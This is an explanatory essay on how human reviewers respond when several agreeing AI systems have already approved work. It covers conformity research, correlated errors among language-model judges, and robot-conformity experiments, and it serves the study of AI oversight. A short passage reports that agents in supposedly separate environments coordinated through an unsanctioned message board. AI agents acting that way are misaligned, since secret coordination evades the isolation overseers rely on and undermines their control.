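# Do Human Overseers Conform When Outnumbered by Agreeing AI Agents?

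## What conformity means and why it matters for oversight

Conformity, in social psychology, means changing one's answer to match that of a group. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the early twentieth century, nearly always with groups of people. AI systems have created a new case, in which a person signing off on a piece of work may find that several of them have already checked it and all agree.

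Suppose a programmer has to approve a change to a company's payment software. Four AI systems have each reviewed the change and approved it. The programmer reads the code and suspects that one step could charge some customers twice. The programmer can block the change, look again, or approve it on the grounds that four systems are unlikely to have missed something. Approving may well be reasonable, since the systems may be very good, but it lets a bug through if all four have made the same mistake. The question is how often people in this position stick with their own correct judgment, and whether facing four agreeing systems instead of one makes a difference.

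The programmer in this example is an overseer, or reviewer, meaning someone whose job is to accept, reject or correct what AI systems produce. The four systems form an AI panel, and they make a unanimous error when they all give the same wrong verdict on a case.

A human reviewer adds safety only if they can contradict the AI panel when it is wrong. Suppose the panel passes 1,000 changes and 20 of them are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything the panel passes lets all 20 through, as if there were no reviewer. Unanimous errors are the hardest to catch because there is no disagreement among the systems to prompt the reviewer to look more closely.

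### Asch's line experiments

The classic evidence that people give way to a unanimous group comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College. In his *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), groups of seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and compared a line on one card with three numbered lines on another, one of which was the same length. Each student in turn called out the number of the matching line, and the group repeated this for 18 trials. All but one of the students were confederates, people secretly working with the experimenter. On 12 critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line, which was off by between 0.75 and 1.75 inches. They answered correctly on the other six to seem trustworthy. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard almost everyone else answer first.

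Asch told the confederates not to argue, look directly at the subject or act surprised. The pressure came from little more than their answers, so the experiment resembles seeing several AI verdicts more closely than it might first appear.

The task was easy, and the 37 students who wrote down their answers individually made errors on 0.7% of the critical trials. The 123 students who faced a majority made errors on 36.8%.

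Later papers give Asch's error rate as either 32% or 37%, and both figures are correct because they come from different studies. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a study of conformity among language models, uses 32%, and *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) uses 37%. The 32% comes from Asch's first report, of 1951, on 50 students. An abridged Lithuanian translation of that report, *Grupės įtaiga asmens sprendimams* (2024, under "Ašas", the Lithuanian spelling of Asch), gives 68% correct answers and 32% errors. The 37% is rounded from the 36.8% in the 1956 study, which Asch had already reported in *Scientific American* in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955).

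Both figures are shares of answers, not people. Of the 123 students, 29 never gave way and six gave way on all 12 critical trials. So about three quarters conformed at least once, and 95% defied the group at least once. Textbooks tend to report only the first of these numbers. The British Psychological Society describes a survey by Griggs of 20 recent books, in which 16 mentioned the people who had conformed at least once and none mentioned those who had defied the group at least once. For oversight, the spread between people matters about as much as the average. Asch found that individuals behaved consistently from trial to trial, so a company that relies on a single reviewer could get someone from either end of the range.

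Asch found that conformity rose with the size of the majority only up to about three people. Participants made errors on 3.6% of critical trials with one opponent, 13.6% with two, and 31.8% with three. With four to fifteen opponents, the rate stayed between about 31% and 37%. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, found only 16 experiments that varied the size of a unanimous majority. Conformity levelled off early in some and kept rising linearly in others.

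Unanimity mattered more. In one version of the experiment in Asch's 1951 report, one confederate always gave the right answer before the subject spoke, and errors fell from 32% to 5.5%. They fell to 10.4% when the ally was a second real subject, who could also give way. But when the ally answered correctly at first and then joined the majority halfway through, errors went back up to 28.5%. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, claiming to have an appointment.

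The ally reduced errors even when he was wrong. In one variation, a confederate broke with the majority by choosing a line still further from the correct one, and the subjects' errors fell to 9%. This dissenter showed that the group could be split, without supporting the right answer. All of Asch's allies were people, so his results do not show whether a dissenting machine would help a human reviewer resist the majority in the same way.

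### Replications, and what money changes

The effect has held up reasonably well, though its size varies. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern (*The power of social influence*, *PLOS ONE*, 2023), with five confederates per group and 202 participants in the analysis. Each participant judged ten sets of lines. The confederates gave wrong answers on six of these, and participants made errors on 33% of those six. Franzen and Mader had no group that judged the lines alone, and they deliberately made some of the comparisons close, so some of these errors may have occurred because participants misjudged the lines rather than conformed.

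Their review of earlier work cites a 1996 analysis by Bond and Smith, which found an average conformity rate of 25% across 44 strict replications. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a register of replications, reports that Ušto and colleagues found a rate of 35.4% in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* describes a 1980 British replication by Perrin and Spencer that found almost no conformity.

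Asch's subjects lost nothing by being wrong, whereas a reviewer usually has something at stake. To test whether stakes matter, Franzen and Mader paid a random half of their participants one Swiss franc per correct answer, on top of the 20 francs everyone received. The error rate in this half was 25%, so the payment reduced conformity but did not eliminate it. A franc is a small sum, and larger rewards might do more. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not reliably predict who would conform, so an employer would probably struggle to identify independent reviewers by testing for these traits.

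Higher stakes may not reduce conformity when the work is hard. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people identified figures they had seen earlier, alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. A cash prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was difficult. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who badly wants to be right and can't tell what the right answer is has good reason to follow the majority. Reviewing a complicated code change is much more like the difficult task than the easy one.

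### Two kinds of conformity, and automation bias

That reasoning describes only one motive for going along with a group. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of influence. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". It leads to informational conformity, which means going along because the group's agreement looks like evidence that the group is right. Normative influence is an influence to meet the positive expectations of others. It leads to normative conformity, which means going along to avoid the discomfort or social cost of standing apart.

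Asch found both kinds of conformity when he interviewed his subjects. Among those who gave way on at least half of the trials, a few said that the majority's answers had looked correct to them. Most had noticed the conflict and concluded that their own eyes must be at fault. Others knew that the majority was wrong but followed it anyway because they could not bear to seem inferior. The first two groups took the majority as evidence, while the last responded to normative pressure. Some of the subjects who held out came to believe that the majority was probably right, but they kept reporting what they saw because they thought the experimenter had asked them to. An overseer needs something like that attitude, since a second opinion that repeats the first gives the company no new information.

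Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences, using 101 students and a version of Asch's task with 24 critical trials. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made 7.1 errors on average. Other students sat behind partitions and saw only lights on a panel, which supposedly showed the choices of three other participants. They made fewer errors, 5.9 on average, but still followed the lights on about a quarter of the critical trials. Some of this conformity may still have been normative, because many of these students did not realise that their answers were anonymous. When Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors behind the partitions rose to 12.5, and about half of the students in that condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. When students instead wrote down their own answer before seeing the lights, on an unsigned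 sheet that they later threw away, errors fell to 1.4.

Bond argues that normative influence is likely to be stronger when people answer publicly and face to face, and informational influence when they answer privately and communicate with the majority indirectly. A reviewer alone at a screen is closer to the second situation, and software cannot ridicule them afterwards for dissenting. Any normative pressure in AI oversight seems likely to come mostly from other people, such as a manager who asks why one employee held up a release that four AI systems had passed.

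Automation bias is a third route to the same wrong approval. It means accepting a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It needs no group, and researchers have mostly studied it with a single machine. Three programmers facing the faulty payment change show the difference:

- One reads the code, suspects the double charge, sees four passes and concludes that the suspicion was a misreading. This is informational conformity.
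- Another stays convinced that the bug is real, but approves the change to avoid an argument about it. This is normative conformity.
- The last sees the passes and never reads the code properly. This is automation bias, and there was no independent judgment for the panel to overturn.

In practice, these causes can overlap. A programmer may skim the code because four systems have passed it, then treat the absence of any obvious problem as confirmation. The company's records would show the same approval in every case. Telling the causes apart requires knowing what the reviewer thought before the verdicts appeared, or whether the reviewer had looked at the code at all by then. The cause also affects which remedy would work. More time to read the code might help a programmer who skimmed it, but not one who approved it despite knowing about the bug.

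### Measuring independent review

Three measures recur in research on people who work with AI. The self-reliance rate, which some papers abbreviate as RSR, is the share of cases in which a person keeps a correct first answer against wrong AI advice. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI verdicts that the reviewer rejects, and the false override rate is the share of correct AI verdicts rejected.

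In a hypothetical case, a reviewer examines 100 code changes and records an initial judgment of each before seeing the panel's verdict. The panel has approved all 100, but ten are faulty.

| The change is | Reviewer's first view | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | Reject | 3 |
| Faulty | Faulty | Approve | 3 |
| Faulty | Sound | Approve | 4 |
| Sound | Sound | Approve | 80 |
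| Sound | Faulty | Approve | 6 |
| Sound | Faulty | Reject | 4 |

The reviewer spotted six of the ten faults at first and stood by that judgment in three cases, which gives a self-reliance rate of 50%. The catch rate is only three in ten because the reviewer never noticed the other four faults. Standing by all six initial judgments would have raised it to 60%. The seven faults the reviewer did not catch are cases of overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. The false override rate is four in 90, or about 4%. It must be reported with the catch rate, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault but also reject every sound change.

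The table also contains six sound changes that the reviewer first thought faulty and then approved, so deferring to the panel corrected the reviewer's mistake. A reviewer who never changed their mind would have blocked ten sound changes instead of four. Conformity is therefore not an error in itself. The aim is for reviewers to defer only when the panel is right, which is hard because its verdict looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

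Asch's results fit this scheme if we assume that the subjects under pressure would have answered correctly on their own. Asch did not record a first answer, but the control group got almost every line right, so the assumption is fair. An error rate of 36.8% then corresponds to a self-reliance rate of about 63%.

Asch's subjects each had to give their own answer, with the others' answers as unrequested advice, so they were not overseers. Most experiments with AI similarly use adviser settings, where the person makes the decision and the AI helps, as when a doctor consults an AI system while making a diagnosis. In an oversight setting, the AI has already done the work and the person checks it, as the programmer does with the payment change.

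The difference could push the results either way. A person whose explicit job is to find faults may feel freer to object than one who has merely received advice. But an overseer can also approve work without forming an opinion about it, and approving is usually the easiest thing to do. Many adviser experiments prevent this by asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice, since a self-reliance rate can't be calculated without that first answer. Those participants have already done the thinking that a hurried overseer might skip, so the experiments may make people look more independent than they would be at work.

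## How much the agreement of several AI systems should count

Whether the programmer should defer to four passes depends on how the systems make mistakes. Their agreement is good evidence if they are accurate and make mistakes on different cases, but much weaker evidence if they tend to fail together.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for trusting a group dates from 1785 and comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It needs two assumptions:

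- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is better than one half.
- Independence: learning that one voter is right or wrong does not change the chance that another is right.

If both hold, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd-sized groups, which cannot tie), and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if each judge is right 68% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 76% of the time, and the majority in a group of nine is right 87% of the time.

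A unanimous verdict would be even more reliable. Nine such judges would all be right in 3.1% of cases and all wrong in about one case in 28,000, so their unanimous verdicts would be correct 99.9% of the time, but rare. If a panel like this is unanimous on a third of its cases, either many of the cases are easy or the judges share their mistakes.

Independence is the assumption that usually fails, and it can fail even if the voters never communicate. The encyclopedia lists common causes that push votes in the same direction, such as shared evidence, methods and distractions. Four AI systems that work separately still read the same code and the same description of what it should do.

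*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines how shared evidence affects Condorcet's jury theorem. In the model, each juror is better than chance at interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors cancels out individual misreadings but does not correct for misleading evidence, such as an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. That probability is usually below 100%, so even a unanimous verdict from a very large jury can leave reasonable doubt.

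Suppose the documentation for the payment software wrongly states that the bank ignores repeated requests. Every system that relies on it will approve the change that charges customers twice. If the documentation is misleading in 5% of cases, adding more AI reviewers that depend on it cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 95%. A programmer who sends the bank a repeated test request has evidence that the panel lacks, and could reasonably keep disagreeing no matter how many systems are on it.

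Adding judges can even reduce accuracy on particular cases. According to the encyclopedia, people who are usually right may do worse than chance on certain kinds of problem, such as when a lying witness seems honest. If nine independent judges each have a 30% chance of being right on such a problem, the majority is wrong 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single judge. A panel of AI systems can therefore be more accurate than a single system on average but less accurate on deceptive cases, where a human check would be most useful.

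### How many votes a panel is worth

One way to express the loss of independence is the effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. The usual formula comes from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The panel counts as k votes if the errors are unrelated (φ = 0), but only one if the judges fail on exactly the same cases (φ = 1).

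Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine large language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would add little, because the formula can never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The first five models supplied 90% of the effective votes that all nine did.

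The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right on about 94%.

The result for unanimous verdicts matters most to a reviewer. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, or wrong about one time in eleven. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to be right on 99.99%. (This is higher than the 99.9% above because this task has three possible answers, and independent judges who err will often choose different wrong ones.) Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented.

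Some of these errors may be due more to ambiguous sentences than to the models. But Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed. The panel was right on 92.7% of those items and still worth only 2.0 votes. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

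People seem to do better than the models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three sets of sentence problems, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But the comparison favors the humans because their own majority defined the right answer, so most of them could never be wrong on the same item. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from the pooled annotations and treated the annotators as interchangeable, so the estimate doesn't show how an actual team of ten reviewers would perform.

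Much larger panels do no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of problem and found that the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. They also estimated how many randomly drawn human labels would match the spread of human opinion as closely as the panel did, and got 2.3 to 3.75, depending on the task. The first figure is more relevant to a reviewer who has to approve or reject a change, because it is based on right and wrong answers.

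Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 RewardBench items. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes carried as much information as 1.4 independent votes, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single model. On 300 items about the safety of responses, the majority was right 68% of the time, less than the models' average of 71%.

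### When a reviewer should give way

If a unanimous panel is right 90.9% of the time, as Kohli's was, the odds that its verdict is correct are about 10 to 1. Those odds fall if a reviewer who is right 90% of the time on such cases, and whose errors are independent of the panel's, reaches the opposite verdict. This reviewer is nine times as likely to disagree with a wrong verdict as with a right one, so the disagreement divides the odds by nine, to about 1.1 to 1, or a 53% chance that the panel is right.

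If the nine verdicts were instead independent binary votes, each with 68% accuracy, the odds that the panel is right would start at about 884 to 1. After the same disagreement they would still be 98 to 1, a 99% chance. The reviewer would see nine identical verdicts in both cases, but should be almost undecided in the first and defer to the panel in the second.

| Accuracy of the dissenting reviewer | Chance the panel is right, if its unanimous verdicts are 90.9% accurate | Chance the panel is right, if it is nine independent votes |
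|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 71% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 53% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 98% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

A reviewer who is right 70% of the time should normally believe either panel, but one who is right 95% of the time should trust their own judgment over the realistic panel's. A reviewer who wrongly assumed the votes were independent would defer to that panel even with 99% accuracy.

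The calculation also assumes that the reviewer and the panel err independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the answer would only change from 53% to 54%. The correlation would matter much more when they agree, because both would be wrong in 3.5% of all cases instead of 0.9%.

When faults are rare, even a reviewer with a good overall record may raise mostly false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier table of 100 code changes suspected 16 of them, but only six were faulty. The panel was right about the other ten, so it was right more often than the reviewer when they disagreed. Blocking all 16 would still be better than approving them if letting a fault through does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as blocking a sound change. A reviewer who believes the panel is probably right can therefore still be right to stop the release.

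#### Why the effective number of votes is not a shortcut

The reliability of unanimous verdicts should be measured directly, because estimates based on n_eff can be too low. A judge with 68% accuracy has odds of 2.125 to 1 of being right. Treating Kohli's panel as 2.18 independent judges means raising 2.125 to the power of 2.18, which gives odds of about 5 to 1, whereas the measured odds were 10 to 1.

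The shortcut fails because n_eff depends only on the average correlation between pairs, which doesn't determine how often the whole panel fails together. For example, three systems that each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.36 between every pair, have an n_eff of 1.7 votes. With these same correlations, all three might miss the same fault 4.2% of the time, or never, if the third catches the fault whenever two miss it.

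Hossain and colleagues also note that a panel's effective number of votes (n_eff) does not predict the accuracy of its majority vote. In one test, they changed the reference answers so that a panel of judges with a shared weakness was wrong more often. The panel's n_eff rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while its majority verdicts became less reliable. A company that wants to know how much to trust a unanimous verdict should therefore collect cases with known answers and count how often its panel is unanimously wrong.

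### Why different systems make the same mistakes

Shared errors matter even with two systems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases where two models both accept the same false claim. Its rate is:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each system accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Two systems that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept the same 1% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 4.2%. The second system is still useful, since one system alone would accept 10%, but it helps much less than it would if the errors were independent.

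The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from five families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would cut the share of faults that both systems miss from 4.2% to 3.3%.

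The actual benefit was smaller. With that probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the other type, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs varied from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would gain far more by testing particular pairs than by picking two different brands. Improving accuracy would help more. If each system in the example missed 5% of faults instead of 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, both would miss only 2.0%.

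These comparisons used probes, while a reviewer normally sees written verdicts, but written verdicts in other studies follow the same pattern. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with each other.

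Models can also agree because they tend to say yes. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own answers without adjustment, false agreement reached 30.2%, mainly because the models accepted too many claims of every kind. It fell to 13.3% once the researchers made the models as selective as the probes. A panel of lenient reviewers will often approve a change unanimously, so its approval is little evidence that the change is good.

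#### The role of capability

AI models often make the same mistakes, and more capable models seem to do so more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for these factors.

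Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected between two accurate models. One possible explanation is that capable models have solved the easy questions, so their remaining mistakes fall on the same hard ones. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using weaker models' performance to measure it. The correlation between leading models on RewardBench barely changed, which suggests that difficulty does not fully explain it.

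*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. These might come from shared training, a habit of reading instructions too literally, or unwritten human grading conventions. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

The system that did the work may also make the same mistakes as the panel. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of answers and a Llama model correct on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model actually scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen when a judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer.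 If one AI system wrote the payment change and four similar ones passed it, all five may share the same misunderstanding.

Combining strong and weak models reduces the overlap in their errors more than combining models from different companies does. In the Hossain study, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only the three strongest models from different companies did better, at 93.3%. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two top-ranked members of a small panel with lower-ranked but less similar models could increase diversity and improve accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

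#### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A company often lacks known answers for the work it wants to check. As a partial solution, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and a reviewer can see this without knowing which claim is true. A reviewer could similarly ask the panel, in separate requests, whether the payment change can charge a customer twice and whether it can never do so.

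Passing this check is only weak evidence that two models are right, because both may accept the false statement and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so they pass just as correct answers would. With the bias towards yes removed, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the models' false agreements, depending on the dataset.

### Agents that see each other's answers

The discussion so far assumes that each system reaches its verdict separately. In many products, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) discuss the work or read each other's comments first. An agent can then copy another's mistake that it would not have made alone.

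Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, showed models the answers of six other agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Five models of that period, including GPT-4o, then answered incorrectly on an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The figure rose to 31.3% when the other agents had given correct answers in earlier rounds.

In more recent experiments by Soffer and colleagues, 12 open-weight models each faced seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time, and 17.4% of the time when the peers were labeled as fellow AI assistants in a study that also included humans. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering cut the rate from 13.3% to 6.7%. A single correct ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference, whereas an ally had sharply reduced errors among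 Asch's students. Designers therefore can't count on one dissenting agent to stop the others in a discussion from conforming.

A group's final consensus may also depend on the opinions its agents start with. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. A group that would drift towards one opinion from an even split could settle on the other if enough agents held it at the beginning. Some groups kept that opinion even after the experimenters removed the stubborn agents that had swayed them. The questions were mostly matters of opinion, so the experiment can't give an error rate for a review panel.

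The reviewer loses the most information when copying hides a disagreement. If two of the four systems had first flagged a possible double charge, then switched to a pass after reading the others' comments, the reviewer would see only four passes and miss the most useful warning available.

Assigning agents separate workspaces is not enough to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the AI evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary.

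### How unanimous errors get past the reviewer

A unanimous error gets through only if the reviewer accepts it, so two probabilities matter:

Rate of unanimous errors that pass = P(unanimous error) × P(reviewer goes along with it)

Kohli's panel made about 29 unanimous errors per 1,000 items. A reviewer who went along with 60% of them would let through about 17. The reviewer's rate of going along with the panel has to be measured on cases where the panel is wrong, rather than taken from their general rate of agreement, because people may also be unusually likely to make mistakes on problems that every AI system gets wrong.

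Adding systems to a panel can make unanimous errors rarer but also make the reviewer more likely to accept them. Suppose a larger panel cuts unanimous errors from 3.0% of cases to 2.5%, but the reviewer, seeing more systems agree, accepts 65% of those errors instead of 50%. The share of cases in which an error gets through then rises from 1.5% to 1.6%. This example assumes that people defer more to larger panels, which has to be checked against the experiments with AI advisers.

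#### Deference and lost ability

The catch rate can fall because the reviewer notices problems as well as before but demands stronger evidence before overruling the panel. It can also fall because the reviewer has become worse at telling faulty work from sound work, perhaps from reading it less carefully. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations.

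The theory assumes that each code change gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer rejects anything above a certain threshold. Two numbers describe this reviewer:

- d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of faulty and sound changes, in standard deviations. A higher value means a better ability to tell them apart.
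- The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher value means that the reviewer needs more convincing before rejecting.

Both come from the catch rate and the false override rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. Here is one hypothetical reviewer in three situations:

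| Situation | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces one AI verdict | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Faces four and defers more | 45% | 2% | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Faces four and reads less carefully | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.70 |

The catch rate falls from 75% to 45% in both of the last two rows. In the second row, false overrides have also dropped and d′ has hardly moved, so the reviewer can still recognise faults but overrules the panel less readily. In the third row, the reviewer makes as many false overrides as before and catches fewer faults, which means that some ability has gone. (The criterion rises there as well, but only because the midpoint has moved closer to the sound changes.)

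Deference of the second kind isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the panel has passed 1,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty. A reviewer who sees one AI verdict catches 15 of the faults and blocks 98 sound changes. The more deferential reviewer catches nine faults and blocks about 20 sound changes. On the theory's assumptions, the stricter threshold makes sense if a missed fault is about 27 times as bad as a wrongly blocked change, and the more lenient one makes sense if it is about six times as bad. The first ratio seems more realistic for payment software, but a company would have to decide that for itself.

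The method can't separate informational from normative conformity, because a reviewer who trusts the panel and one who fears an argument would both raise the threshold. It is also uninformative for a reviewer who approves everything, since both rates are then zero. But it could stop a company from paying for better training when the reviewer already sees the faults.

### Whether people allow for shared sources

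Even a reviewer who understood all of this could fail to apply it, as people often do in simpler settings. Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were separate. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann asked people to estimate an unknown number from several reports. Each report was the average of a signal shared by all the reports and a signal of its own. Participants had the information they needed to correct for the overlap, and some did, but many counted the shared signal several times.

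In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil found a similar pattern with news articles. People who read several articles that all relied on one original source were about as confident in the claim as people whose articles relied on different sources.

Neither experiment involved AI verdicts. The reviewer's task is harder in that news articles can cite their common source, but nothing in four code reviews shows that the systems learned from similar data or tend to misread the same kind of instruction. Different product names may make the systems seem more independent than they are. Telling reviewers about the overlap might help, but they could then give the agreement too little weight. Kohli's unanimous panel provided much less evidence than nine independent votes would have, yet it was still right ten times out of eleven.

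## Experiments with groups of robots

Asch's subjects faced other people, so his results do not show whether a unanimous group of machines would sway anyone. Researchers first tested this by repeating his procedure with robots in place of the confederates. These experiments show how people react when several machines openly agree on something that looks wrong. However, the robots followed scripts and had none of the abilities of an AI system that reviews code, and the participants, like Asch's, were not overseers.

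### Early experiments that found no conformity

*A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) recreated Asch's procedure with 58 cm humanoid NAO robots. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment more fully. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 19 students each sat at the end of a row of four robots and answered last. Another 23 sat with four human actors, and 36 worked alone, 18 on each of two tasks. Each robot had its own outfit and the recorded voice of one of the actors.

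One task was to match lines. After a short warm-up, the group gave the wrong answer on all 30 comparisons, of which half were easy and half were hard. In the other task, each member of the row read out a different verb and gave its past tense. The group always added "-ed", which is acceptable for "dive" but wrong for "run". The students often did the same when they sat with people, but only slightly more often with robots than alone:

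| Share of students' answers ending in "-ed" | Alone | With four robots | With four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs with only an irregular past tense | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Verbs with two accepted forms | 39% | 43% | 59% |

On the easy lines, students made errors 2% of the time when alone and 1% when with robots. Students who followed the human group on the lines also tended to follow it on the verbs, but students who sat with robots showed almost no such link.

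The experiment was too small to show that robots had no influence. Under the statistical model, robots could have multiplied the odds of a matching answer on the clear-cut items by anything from about one-third to nine. The human group raised those odds at least twelvefold, so the evidence that people and robots differ is much stronger than the evidence that robots have no effect.

Shiomi and Hagita (2016), in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?*, tested a larger group of robots that acted in unison. They used six Sota robots, which are desktop humanoids 28 cm tall, and a seventh ran the session. Each of 20 participants judged lines in three conditions: alone, with robots that answered one by one, and with robots that all answered at once and then turned to look at the participant. The robots were wrong on 12 of 18 trials. Participants felt more pressure from the synchronised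 robots, although the average rating was still below the middle of the scale. They also made somewhat more errors with the synchronised robots than alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Salomons and colleagues describe Shiomi and Hagita's study as failing to find conformity on a task with a clear answer, but the wrong lines differed from the right one by only 1 to 3 mm, and participants saw them from 1.8 metres away. Shiomi and Hagita also did not test conformity against the condition in which people worked alone. They compared synchronised robots with robots that took turns, so their result shows only that synchronising the robots did not clearly make people conform more.

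### Adults resisted and children did not

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) provide the best evidence that adults resist conforming to robots on an easy task. They used Asch's original line lengths and randomly assigned 60 adults to judge the lines alone, with three human confederates or with three NAO robots. The robots had different voices and eye colours and occasionally looked at the participant after answering.

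Human confederates made the adults less accurate on the critical trials. Adults who sat with robots were, if anything, slightly more accurate than those who worked alone. The reported statistics imply that adults who sat with human confederates repeated their wrong answer on only about 12% of critical trials, far less often than Asch's subjects did.

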